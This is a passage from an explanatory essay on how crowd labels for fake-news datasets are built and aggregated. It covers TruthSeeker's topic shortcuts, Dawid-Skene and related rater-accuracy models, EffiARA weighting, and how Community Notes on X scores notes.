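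This is a lot for 40 words to achieve without any information about the facts. The counts show how it is possible:

| Name in the tweet | Tweets labelled true | Tweets labelled false | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 44 | 10,620 | 99.6% |
| Harris | 0 | 2,584 | 100% |
| Trump | 6,229 | 3,651 | 37.0% |

The pattern extends beyond politicians. Tweets containing "vaccines", "immunity", "pfizer" or "michigan" were consistently false in the dataset, while those containing "marijuana", "wealth" or "terrorism" were always true. A detector trained on these labels could learn to flag any tweet that mentions Biden, accurate or not.

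One cause is the way the tweets were collected. Each search started with a few keywords, so the tweets for one statement tend to share those words and, if most of them agree with it, the same truth value. The dataset has 2,584 tweets about Harris, roughly what nineteen average statements would bring in. If PolitiFact rated all nineteen false, a detector would learn from thousands of tweets that the name itself is a sign of falsehood. The dataset's overall balance of 700 true and 700 false statements doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't hold within each topic.

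The LIAR dataset supports this explanation. It also comes from PolitiFact, but it contains about 12,800 individual statements rather than many tweets about each of a smaller number of statements. The same 40-word test scored 39.5% on LIAR, below the 49.3% for guessing, so political subject matter alone doesn't produce the shortcut.

Time may be another cause. PolitiFact rates few claims as true, so Dadkhah and colleagues may have had to go further back to find 700 true statements than 700 false ones. That would fit with the pandemic words being on the false side. Thibault and colleagues didn't run their test for time-related shortcuts on TruthSeeker, but the file with timestamps would allow it.

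These counts probably describe PolitiFact's verdicts on the statements rather than the truth values computed from the workers' answers. If even 1% of the tweets about Harris had disputed the false statements, about 26 tweets should have been labelled true, but none were. Thibault and colleagues also list no tweets as "unknown", and they write that the tweets' labels were based on the corresponding PolitiFact claims. The computed labels are therefore probably less lopsided. How much less depends on how many people disagreed with the statements they tweeted about.

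### A high score from learning topics

Dadkhah and colleagues trained several versions of BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, along with simpler detectors. They describe the results as a "profound improvement" for short texts. A paper by other researchers, *Detecting Fake News in Social Media* (2025), reports an accuracy of 93% on the dataset with a random forest and 68% with a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples.

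Mor reached 96% with a small BERT variant, but this figure shows very little because the label was based on the workers' majority answer, which the model received as input along with the tweet and the statement.

Even a genuine score of 93% could come mostly from recognising topics. Suppose PolitiFact has rated the statement "The governor has banned barbecues" false, and the search finds 120 tweets that repeat the statement and 13 that debunk it. A developer randomly puts 80% of the tweets in the training set and the rest in the test set. The detector sees about a hundred tweets about governors and barbecues, nearly all labelled false, and learns to call every such tweet false. It will be right on about 90% of the test tweets, but wrong on every one that debunks the statement.

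Every label in this example is correct, and three careful workers would probably agree on nearly all of them. Neither an agreement coefficient nor the test score would reveal a problem. The detector would fail when the governor really did ban something, or when a rumour spread about someone else. Hiring thirty workers per tweet wouldn't help, because the shortcut comes from the choice of statements and the searches.

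Thibault and colleagues tested an early 2024 version of GPT-4 without training it on TruthSeeker. It reached a macro F1 of 81.0%, or 81.9% with web search. Because it couldn't learn from the dataset's training examples that tweets about Biden are false, its score is a more realistic indication of how well a detector can classify these tweets. The gap between 81% and 93% doesn't measure the effect of the shortcut, though, because the two tests used different models and probably different tweets.

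A better test would keep all the tweets about one statement on the same side of the split, as Mor did. The detector then can't recognise a test statement from training, but it can still predict labels from names. If nearly all the statements about Biden are false on both sides, a detector that labels every statement about Biden false will do well even on statements that weren't in its training data. Developers could hold out whole topics instead, or collect true statements about the same people.

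They could also use the agreement labels to report accuracy separately for tweets that disagree with their statement. In the barbecue example, the detector would score 100% on the tweets that agree and 0% on those that disagree.

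## Estimating each rater's accuracy without an answer key

TruthSeeker's labels come from a majority vote, which gives the best and worst raters equal influence. This wastes information, because the average worker made enough judgments to show quite precisely how careful they were. The researchers couldn't measure a worker's accuracy directly by comparing their answers with the right ones, because they didn't have the right answers and had hired the workers to provide them.

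Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things. Their method estimates how often each doctor makes mistakes without knowing the patients' true answers. It is still a common starting point for combining crowd labels.

### Hidden labels and error tables

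The Dawid-Skene model treats each item's true label as a hidden quantity. It also gives each rater an error table, which lists how likely they are to give each answer for each true label. Here is one for an imaginary rater who calls a story fake only when they are quite sure:

| | Answers "real" | Answers "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Story is real | 99% | 1% |
| Story is fake | 70% | 30% |

If half of the stories are fake, this rater is right only 64.5% of the time. But their "fake" label is strong evidence, because they use it 30 times as often for fake stories as for real ones. Their "real" label is weak evidence, since they use it only 1.4 times as often for real stories as for fake ones. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. A rater who clicks "real" nine times out of ten for both real and fake stories has two identical rows, and their answers don't affect the result.

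With the error tables in hand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item's true label is k:

P(k | answers) ∝ π_k × θ₁(answer 1 | k) × θ₂(answer 2 | k) × …

Here π_k is the share of all items with label k, and θ₁(answer 1 | k) is the entry in the first rater's table for the answer they gave. Dividing by the total over all labels makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Since the tables are unknown too, the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables:

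1. Start with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. Count how often each rater gave each answer to items with each provisional label. This gives the error tables, and the shares of the labels give π.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. An item that is 80% likely to be fake now counts as 0.8 of a fake item and 0.2 of a real one.

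Statisticians call this alternation the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

### One accurate rater against two weaker ones

Suppose that real and fake stories are equally common. A rater who is right 90% of the time calls a story fake, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time call it real. The first answer is nine times as likely if the story is fake (0.9 against 0.1). Each of the other answers is two thirds as likely if the story is fake (0.4 against 0.6). The odds that the story is fake are therefore

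9 × (2/3)² = 4

or 4 to 1, although the majority said "real". Six of the weaker raters would all have to say "real" to outweigh the accurate one.

The result also depends on the share of fake stories. If only one story in five is fake, the odds that a story is fake start at 1 to 4, and the three answers bring them back to even. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two of three raters choose category 1, but category 1 has a probability of only 11%. The probability is low in large part because category 2 is four times as common. If the categories were equally common, the same answers would give category 1 a probability of 34%.

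A vote that weights each rater by their accuracy would get the first example wrong, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9. The right weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is correct, which is 2.2 for the accurate rater and 0.4 for each of the others. In a test in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), a cruder vote, weighted by one reliability score per rater, gave the same results as a plain majority when there were three raters. Dawid-Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than the majority did. The gap grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed members of a category more often than they raised false alarms, an error pattern that a full table can represent. The raters seem to have been simulated, so these gains may not carry over to people judging news.

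### Learning who is accurate from who agrees

In those examples we knew the raters' accuracy in advance. To see how the method estimates it, suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same 100 posts, half of them fake. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each rater a single accuracy instead of a full table. All three agree on 50 posts. Ana disagrees with the other two on 10, Ben on another 20, and Cleo on the remaining 20.

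The provisional labels come from the majority vote. Ana matches it on 90 of the 100 posts, and Ben and Cleo on 80 each, so the first accuracy estimates are 90%, 80% and 80%. After many rounds, the estimates settle at about 95%, 72% and 72%.

| Votes | Posts | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 50 | 99% | 99% |
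| Ana disagrees | 10 | 64% | 28% |
| Ben disagrees | 20 | 90% | 95% |
| Cleo disagrees | 20 | 90% | 95% |

So the method chooses Ana's label on all ten posts where Ben and Cleo outvote her. She agrees with each of them on 70 posts, while they agree with each other on only 60. If all three make their mistakes independently, the best explanation is that Ana is usually right and that Ben and Cleo often mislabel different posts.

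The result depends on raters' answers being independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. Without it, one could not multiply the entries from the tables.

The method also needs many ratings from each person. Passonneau and Carpenter calculate that if a rater gets 80 of 100 items right, their true accuracy lies between about 74% and 86%. The usual formula gives 72% to 88%, and this range would widen to 62% to 98% with only the eighteen ratings of an average CREDBANK worker, even with an answer key. A full table for CREDBANK's five answers has twenty numbers to estimate, more than the average worker's ratings. TruthSeeker's workers would be much easier to assess if a developer has their individual votes. A developer with only the merged labels needs other methods, which correct errors while training the detector.

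### When most raters share an error

In an earlier example, 101 raters were each right 75% of the time on 70 straightforward items and 25% of the time on 30 misleading ones, or 60% overall. A fact-checker who is right 90% of the time on both kinds now joins them.

An ordinary rater appears to be 75% accurate when measured against the majority's labels, which are wrong for practically all of the misleading items. The fact-checker appears to be right on 63 of the straightforward items but only 3 of the misleading ones, or 66% overall. The Dawid-Skene estimates would therefore rank the most accurate person below the typical rater. Repeating the steps does not help, because each round gives more weight to raters who agree with the crowd's labels, which reinforces those labels. The method would also assign near certainty to the 30 wrong labels, since it counts each of the 101 answers as separate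 evidence.

Passonneau and Carpenter describe a milder version of this in a task where raters marked names in text and tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot ones. The Dawid-Skene model also relies on agreement between raters, so using it in place of an agreement coefficient doesn't remove the problem.

Workers who copy the same chatbot cause a similar problem. In the earlier case of eleven raters, five of whom copied a chatbot, the majority matches the chatbot on about 99% of items, so the first round would estimate the copiers' accuracy at 99% instead of the actual 80%. From then on, the other six would have almost no influence.

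*Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) argues that existing methods don't model correlations among raters well enough. Its model lets raters' reliability vary among groups of items with the same true label. This could separate misleading fake stories from obvious ones, but the model still has to infer each group's label from the votes.

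A more basic ambiguity is that the model fits the votes equally well if "real" and "fake" are swapped in all the estimated labels and every accurate rater is treated as inaccurate, and vice versa. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, point out this symmetry in related models and deal with it through the starting values. Starting from the majority vote amounts to assuming that most raters do better than chance, which is reasonable for most labelling jobs but much less safe for well-made fake news.

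Some extensions add the difficulty of each item. GLAD, a model from 2009, makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the rater's ability multiplied by how easy the item is. On the hardest items, a rater with positive ability drops to 50%, so GLAD can represent a story that leaves people guessing but not one that fools most of them. Wullschleger and colleagues use models from educational testing, where the simplest formula is

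P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A rater with ability 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, but only 27% of the time on an item of difficulty 2, so the second item can represent a misleading story. Researchers can also identify such a story from the votes if it misleads mostly weaker raters, but not if it misleads weaker and stronger raters equally.

On most of their six datasets, Wullschleger and colleagues' estimates of ability and difficulty correlated highly with estimates made using the right answers. Methods that learned from individual raters' answers could improve a classifier's F1 over training on majority-vote labels, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also adds difficulty to Dawid-Skene, along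 with guessing and how well an item separates good raters from bad.

These models can be applied to fact-checkers instead of crowd workers. *Multi-Agent Fact Checking* (Verma, Mohajer and Touri, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns a single error rate for each fact-checker, the same for true and false claims. A single rate would not capture the difference if a fact-checker rarely approved false claims but often rejected true ones on a technicality.

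### Correcting for political bias

Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, model one reason why raters might share errors, which is that people favour information that fits their beliefs. They place each rater and each item on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 1 (very conservative). The chance that a rater calls an item true is

P("true") = e^(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + pz])

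Here c is the rater's position, s is the item's position, and z is 0 if the item is true and 1 if it is false. The number p says how much the rater goes by the truth instead of their politics, and a larger a makes everyone less inclined to answer "true". An EM algorithm estimates all of these from the votes. (Community Notes also places raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints.)

When a = 2, a very liberal rater (c = 0) with p = 0.5 calls 37% of false stories with a liberal slant true, and also 37% of *true* stories with a conservative slant. If the method can work out the slants, it can treat this rater's "false" as very strong evidence against a liberal story, because the rater never rejects a true one. The same label is weak evidence against a conservative story, because the rater rejects 63% of the true ones and 86% of the false ones. The formula can't represent a rater who is neutral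 but careless, because it assumes that a rater with no political bias (p = 1) never calls a true story false.

For the experiment, 110 Mechanical Turk workers labelled twelve statements about gun control. Of these workers, 57 leaned liberal, 42 leaned conservative and 11 leaned neither way. They judged whether each statement was a factual statement or an opinion, regardless of whether it was true, and gave 1,213 labels, excluding "I don't know" answers. A separate group of 47 workers judged whether a liberal or a conservative would be more likely to use each statement in a debate.

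Workers' politics had no significant relation to the direction of their mistakes across all twelve statements (a correlation of −0.086, p = 0.37). Gemalmaz and Yin found a clearer relation in the hardest statements alone, such as −0.255 for the hardest three. They tried five such subsets, so this is weaker evidence than a single test planned in advance. The evidence is also mixed for truth judgments. Gemalmaz and Yin cite a 2020 experiment in which workers tended to believe speakers from the party they had voted for, but Draws and colleagues later found no evidence of this.

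Gemalmaz and Yin compared their method with seven others, including majority voting and GLAD. Theirs was almost always the most accurate, and its lead grew with the number of workers. But with only twelve statements, one more correct label raises accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. They repeated the comparison with 100 random samples of workers for each smaller crowd size, which reduces the uncertainty about workers but not the uncertainty from having so few statements.

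The answer key is also debatable. "Gun bans alleviate intimate partner homicide" is labeled factual, while "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" is labeled opinion. Both are claims that guns, or restrictions on them, affect how many people die. The factual statements came from Wikipedia and the opinions from a debating site, and Gemalmaz and Yin removed obvious clues such as statistics from the factual ones.

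In simulations with 25 workers and 100 items each, the method did best when workers were strongly biased and held widely spread or polarised views. When most workers held similar views, it was only about as good as the best existing methods. When workers rarely gave the preferred answer, majority vote could be the best choice. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated workers followed the method's own formula.

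Bias-aware aggregation helps most when raters of different politics make opposite mistakes, though a balanced majority vote would already partly cancel these out. It does little to correct an error that nearly all raters share.

### Hidden test questions

The most direct remedy for shared error is to have experts label some of the items. Researchers can mix these items in with the rest, without telling raters which ones they are, and count each rater's mistakes. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes Dawid-Skene as an approximation to this method. This method uses the same formula as Dawid-Skene to combine the answers, but takes the error tables from the counted mistakes instead of estimating them with EM.

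Known answers also show which label is which and make it possible to use very few raters. With two raters and two labels, there are four possible combinations of votes, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. The Dawid-Skene model has five unknowns in this case, so the votes alone can't determine them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two AI models' answers about code comments and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

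A handful of test questions is enough to catch careless raters but not to measure accuracy. A pass mark of eight out of ten lets through 17% of raters whose accuracy is 60% and rejects 7% of those whose accuracy is 90%. With twenty questions and a pass mark of sixteen, both figures fall to about 5%.

The test questions also have to resemble the real items. An obviously false statement can show whether raters are paying attention, but it is a poor test of how they would judge a plausible fabrication. With realistic news questions, raters can often look up the answer, because most claims with known answers are ones that fact-checkers have already published verdicts on. A rater who finds the verdict online will do well on the test but may still be unable to judge a new rumour.

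Even knowing each rater's exact accuracy wouldn't correct the labels of the 30 misleading items in the earlier example. The test questions would correctly put the fact-checker at 90% and the others at 60%. But on a typical misleading item, about 76 ordinary raters are wrong and 25 are right. If the votes are assumed to be independent, that surplus of 51 wrong votes easily outweighs the fact-checker's vote. Realistic test questions can, however, show that most of the crowd fails the same ones. The researcher then knows that more votes won't help with such items and can send them to experts.

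### EffiARA: judging raters by their consistency

Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, use a simpler method called EffiARA, which scores raters by how well they agree with other raters and with themselves. They tested it on a new dataset about the war between Russia and Ukraine.

They took 350 claims from EUvsDisinfo, a website that debunks pro-Kremlin disinformation, and paired each with the ten most relevant posts they could find on X. Six volunteers, all final-year computer science students, then each spent ten hours labelling as many pairs as they could. They chose "misinfo" if the post repeated the false claim, "debunk" if it contradicted it and "other" if it did neither, so, as in TruthSeeker, they didn't have to decide what was true. They also rated their confidence from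 1 to 5. The dataset has 2,096 pairs, of which 440 are "misinfo", 146 "debunk" and 1,510 "other".

Judging whether a post repeated a false claim was harder than it sounds. One false claim discussed in the paper is that mosques stayed open during the COVID lockdown while churches had to close. If a post says only that churches had to close, a rater must know which half of the claim was false to tell whether the post repeats the falsehood.

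To save time, Cook and colleagues gave only about a third of the pairs to two students. Each remaining pair went to one student, and students relabelled half of these pairs two weeks later. Each student shared about 60 pairs with each of four others. (The paper gives 80, but its formula yields 60.) The mean alpha between students was 0.581 in the first version of the paper and 0.578 in the revised one. Students agreed more closely with their own earlier answers (0.701).

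The reliability of student i is

r_i = λ × a_ii + (1 − λ) × e_i

where a_ii is the alpha between the student's first and second answers, and λ sets how much this counts. The other part, e_i, is the student's average alpha with the four others, after multiplying each value by that other student's reliability. Everyone starts with a reliability of 1. One then recalculates the scores repeatedly, dividing by their mean each time so that the average stays at 1, until they stop changing.

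Both parts of the formula measure reliability, not validity. A student who misreads the claim about churches the same way every time will agree perfectly with themselves, and one who reads it correctly when the others don't will lose points for disagreeing, as the fact-checker did under Dawid-Skene.

### Soft labels and weighted training

Cook and colleagues turned each answer into a soft label based on the student's confidence. With "debunk" merged into "other", the probability of the chosen label is

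P = 1/2 + 1/2 × (confidence − 1) / 4

so a confidence of 5 gives 100%, 3 gives 75% and 1 gives 50%. If two students labelled a pair, its soft label is the average of theirs, weighted by reliability. For hard-label training, they kept only the more probable label.

Reliability also affects how much each pair counts in training. A detector learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its predictions move away from the labels. Cook and colleagues describe their weighted loss in words, but the standard form for one pair is

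loss = −w × Σ q_k log p_k

where q_k is the probability of label k in the soft label, p_k is the detector's prediction and w is the weight, here taken from the reliability of whoever labelled the pair. With a hard label, q_k is 1 for one label and 0 for the other.

They trained two language models, TwHIN-BERT-large and Llama-3.2-1B, in each of these ways:

| Training labels | Weighting | Macro F1, BERT | Macro F1, Llama |
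|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | 0.699 | 0.738 |
| Hard | Agreement with others | 0.698 | 0.726 |
| Hard | Agreement with oneself | 0.690 | 0.751 |
| Hard | Both equally | 0.677 | 0.726 |
| Soft | None | 0.691 | 0.730 |
| Soft | Agreement with others | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| Soft | Agreement with oneself | 0.722 | 0.732 |
| Soft | Both equally | 0.740 | 0.756 |

Soft labels alone slightly lowered the scores but brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. The average gap fell from 0.151 to 0.071 for BERT and from 0.116 to 0.093 for Llama. The highest scores came from soft labels with both kinds of agreement. The improvement over unweighted hard labels was statistically significant for BERT (p = 0.008) but not for Llama (p = 0.675).

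It's doubtful that rater reliability caused even the BERT improvement. The significance test compared soft labels with weighting to hard labels without it, so it changed two things at once, and Cook and colleagues had picked the best of six weighted versions. The weights themselves were also nearly equal:

| Student | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.071 | 0.960 | 1.011 |
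| 2 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 1.011 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.891 | 1.157 | 1.038 |
| 5 | 1.119 | 0.824 | 0.959 |
| 6 | 0.945 | 1.068 | 1.007 |

Student 5 agreed most with the others but least with their own earlier answers, and student 4 did the reverse. Across the six students, the two scores correlate at about −0.95. This may be a coincidence in such a small group, but it makes the scores almost cancel out when combined, leaving the weights within about 4% of 1. If student 4 is certain that a post is misinformation and student 5 chooses "other" with a confidence of 3, weighting raises the probability of misinformation from 62.5% to 64.0%. Adjustments this small seem unlikely to raise the score from 0.691 to 0.740, so much of the difference is probably due to chance.

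Cook and colleagues drew their test data from 556 pairs that two students had labelled the same way, both with a confidence of at least 3. Only 80 of these pairs were misinformation. They split the pairs into five parts and tested on each in turn, so every test had about 16 examples of misinformation. At a score of around 0.74, recognising one more example would add roughly 0.025. BERT's gain of 0.041 over unweighted hard labels is therefore equivalent to recognising one or two more examples per test.

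Keeping only pairs on which students agreed also favours easy items. Misinformation made up 14% of these pairs but 23% of the rest, which suggests that students found misinformation harder to agree on. A post like the one about churches would probably drop out of the test. But if both students misread it the same way, it would stay in with the wrong label, and a detector that learned their mistake would be marked correct.

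*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as a software package and describes a second use for it, which is replacing low-scoring raters. In a project on how Chinese news frames its topics, the team replaced a low-scoring rater with a high-scoring one, and mean alpha rose from 0.396 to 0.465. Some increase was likely whether or not the labels became more accurate, because raters score higher when they agree with the others. A comparison with expert labels would show whether the replaced rater was careless or was right more often than the others.

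Six students who had agreed on guidelines together also differ greatly from an open crowd. They had little reason to click at random, which may be why their weights were so similar. Reliability scores might be more useful on Mechanical Turk, where some workers do click at random, and Cook and colleagues suggest testing this. But the test would need workers to label far more of the same items than they usually do in crowdsourcing jobs. If CREDBANK had assigned its events randomly, two average workers would have shared only about 0.3 events, far too few to calculate an alpha.

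## Community Notes ratings as labels

Community Notes, the volunteer programme on X (formerly Twitter), collects more ratings than most crowdsourcing jobs. By June 2026, 1,408,000 users had written or rated at least one note, according to an update of Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford's *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). X publishes the notes, ratings and contributor data every day, together with its scoring code, so anyone can use them as a crowd-labelled dataset.

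A contributor who writes a note also marks the post as misleading or not misleading. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's help page explains that the platform shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. A researcher can therefore take three different labels from the same data:

| Label | Who or what decides | Why it can differ from the truth about the post |
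|---|---|---|
| The post is misleading | The contributor who wrote the note | One person may be mistaken or partisan |
| The note is helpful | Other contributors | An accurate note can be irrelevant or unwelcome |
| X showed the note | X's scoring program | A good note can have too few ratings or divide the raters |

Suppose someone posts, "My toddler has just finished a doctorate," and a contributor marks this as misleading and explains how long a doctorate takes. The note is accurate, but most raters will find it unhelpful because the post is a joke. A developer who treats the low rating as evidence that the post is true would label a false claim as true.

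Raters can attach the tag "Note Not Needed" in such cases. X acknowledges in its documentation that ratings are "often a reflection of both a note and the associated post", so a low rating may mean only that the rater likes the post. A "helpful" rating supports the post if the note's writer marked the post as not misleading. A developer therefore has to combine the rating with the writer's classification, much as TruthSeeker combines a tweet's agreement label with PolitiFact's verdict.

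### How X scores a note

X's main scoring program predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The actual ratings count as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Here μ is an overall mean, i_u is the rater's general leniency and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating.

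The program infers viewpoints by looking at which raters like the same notes, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing. It searches for the values that bring its predicted ratings closest to the actual ones. Each rater and each note gets a single number for viewpoint, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports is "to avoid overfitting". A disagreement that doesn't follow the main political divide, such as one between supporters of two football clubs, may therefore fit the scale badly.

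The program also penalises large values, with a penalty of 0.15 for i_u and i_n but only 0.03 for the viewpoints (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). When a shared viewpoint can explain why people like a note, the program therefore tends to attribute their ratings to the viewpoint rather than to the note.

An example with two notes, each with 100 ratings, shows the effect. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of 1 and right-wing raters −1, and all would give a typical note 0.3 on average (μ + i_u = 0.3).

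| | Left-wing raters who say "helpful" | Right-wing raters who say "helpful" | "Helpful" overall | Note's own term, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Note B | 38 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 76% | 0.42 |

For note A, the left-wing average is 0.95 and the right-wing average is 0.10. Without penalties, this gives two equations:

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0.95

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0.10

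Adding them gives an i_n of 0.225, and the penalties reduce it to about 0.20. Note B needs no viewpoint term because both sides like it equally. Its i_n is 0.76 − 0.3 = 0.46 before penalties and 0.42 after.

X shows a note if its i_n is at least 0.40, its f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. Note B qualifies but note A doesn't, although A has more "helpful" ratings. More support from the same side would hardly help A. Another 20 left-wing ratings, 19 of them "helpful", would raise its overall share of "helpful" ratings to 81% but leave its i_n at about 0.20.

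A note that meets the conditions gets the status "Currently Rated Helpful". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses a cut-off of −0.08 for "Currently Rated Not Helpful" in its replication, while X's documentation describes a test on an upper confidence bound. All other notes have the status "Needs More Ratings".

Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, which gives more influence to raters who seem more accurate, X's model gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality once it has accounted for ideology. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point this out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, argue that it slows consensus, and propose a quality parameter for each rater.

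X excludes some raters altogether. According to *Contributor scores*, a copy of its documentation, ratings from people who write notes count in the second round of scoring only if those people have at least five "helpful" notes for every "not helpful" one. The program also removes raters whose ratings often conflict with the final status. These rules keep out vandals, but they also penalise someone who is right when most others are wrong. Like CREDBANK's bonus for the most common answer, they give people a reason to guess what everyone else will say.

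### Labels that change

A note's status can change for two weeks after its creation before X locks it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a post about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note became "helpful" after about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later its status was "Needs More Ratings" again. Two researchers who downloaded the data a day apart could have recorded different labels for the same note, even though the facts had not changed. Using only locked statuses avoids this inconsistency, but it doesn't undo the effect of a successful campaign to vote a note down.

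X also changes its scoring rules. In November 2025, it added a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main program has evaluated them. Two months earlier, *Request a Note* (2025) had reproduced 99.7% of note statuses from X's public code and data. In Laprevotte's later reconstruction, only 59% of the notes that X had published met the main program's conditions for both i_n and f_n. Part of the gap comes from the reconstruction, which matches X's program only moderately well. But a dataset that combines notes from before and after the change uses different standards for the same label.

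### Why "not shown" does not mean "accurate"

Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X showed 91,670 of them, or 10.7%. The other 89.3% includes notes that X rated "not helpful", so the share left at "Needs More Ratings" must be somewhat lower. Laprevotte cites earlier research which found that X never showed a note on 91% of the posts that had at least one proposed.

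Many of these notes simply ran out of raters. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on i_n works like adding about nine imaginary ratings to every note, none of which finds it helpful. If r̄ is the average amount by which k real ratings exceed what the rest of the formula predicts, then

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

A note needs an r̄ of 0.44 to reach the threshold of 0.40 if it has 100 ratings, 0.58 if it has 20, and 0.76 if it has ten. With five ratings it would need 1.12, which is practically impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

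The fraction in this formula equals the Spearman-Brown reliability of k ratings when a single rating has a reliability of 0.10, which is roughly the reliability of one CREDBANK rater. X's caution about small numbers of ratings is therefore reasonable, but it means "Needs More Ratings" should be taken literally.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had this status and met all the main program's conditions except the one for i_n. About a third of them (178,783) would eventually qualify if they kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had, but most did not keep receiving them. Among those old enough to have a complete record, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% got none after the third.

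Some evidence suggests that many unshown notes are about as good as some that X shows. Laprevotte designed an alternative rule that publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. In a replay of the data, the rule added 35,945 notes. Laprevotte judged them using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, since people who come across a post in their own feed may already have opinions about it. These contributors rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's program published.

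Notes that both systems published did better, at 92.0%, so X's decisions contain information about quality. Near the threshold, however, X's decision to show a note may depend more on how many people rated it than on how good it is. These ratings also measure helpfulness, so they can't establish how many of the added notes were accurate.

Treating "not shown" as "accurate" could mislabel most of the posts in a dataset. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 posts with proposed notes are misleading, and that X shows notes on 90 of the misleading posts and none of the accurate ones. Of the remaining 910 posts, 760 are misleading, so labeling them all accurate would be wrong 84% of the time. Posts with no proposed notes are probably accurate more often, but some may be false posts that no contributor happened to see.

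### Comparisons with experts

*Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) compared the first eight months of the programme, then called Birdwatch, with professional fact-checks. The data contained 15,445 notes on 11,871 tweets. Most tweets had only one or two notes, and one very active user was the only person to have judged 643 of the tweets. About 5% of labels made from these notes would therefore be that user's opinion alone.

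For each of 5,322 tweets, software proposed the ten most similar claims from a collection of fact-checks. Three Mechanical Turk workers then picked the claim that matched or answered that none did. This produced 2,208 matched tweets, and the majority of a tweet's notes decided the crowd's label. Leaving out the 415 tweets whose claims the fact-checkers had called uncertain or unverifiable, the results were:

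| Fact-checkers' verdict on the claim | Crowd: misleading | Crowd: not misleading | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |

The crowd matched the experts on 1,492 of 1,793 tweets (83%), which Saeed and colleagues describe as high agreement. Labeling every tweet misleading would have matched the experts on 89%. The crowd chose "misleading" for 93% of the tweets with claims that weren't credible and 85% of those with credible claims, so its label barely distinguishes the two groups. Excluding ties, Cohen's kappa is only 0.06.

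This doesn't mean that contributors were nearly guessing, because they mostly write notes on posts they already suspect, so the comparison includes very few of the accurate posts they rightly ignored. A tweet can also mislead people even if the matched claim is credible. For example, Joe Biden joked that he had joined the Senate 120 years ago, and someone tweeted about it as if he had meant it. Fact-checkers confirmed the quotation, while a contributor marked the tweet as misleading. Both were right, but the comparison counts the contributor's label as an error.

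Saeed and colleagues found that contributors and fact-checkers most often disagreed because a tweet made several claims and they had judged different ones. Some matches between tweets and fact-checks were also wrong. In a manual check of the 500 most promising tweets, 75 had a matching fact-check, and the workers had found the right one for 63.

The agreement is also weak evidence that the crowd could judge new claims. Most of the matched tweets repeated something that fact-checkers had already examined, and only 129 of the 2,208 tweets received a note before the fact-check was published. PolitiFact was among the sources that contributors cited most, so some contributors were presumably passing on an expert label, like the paid workers who found PolitiFact's verdict through a web search.

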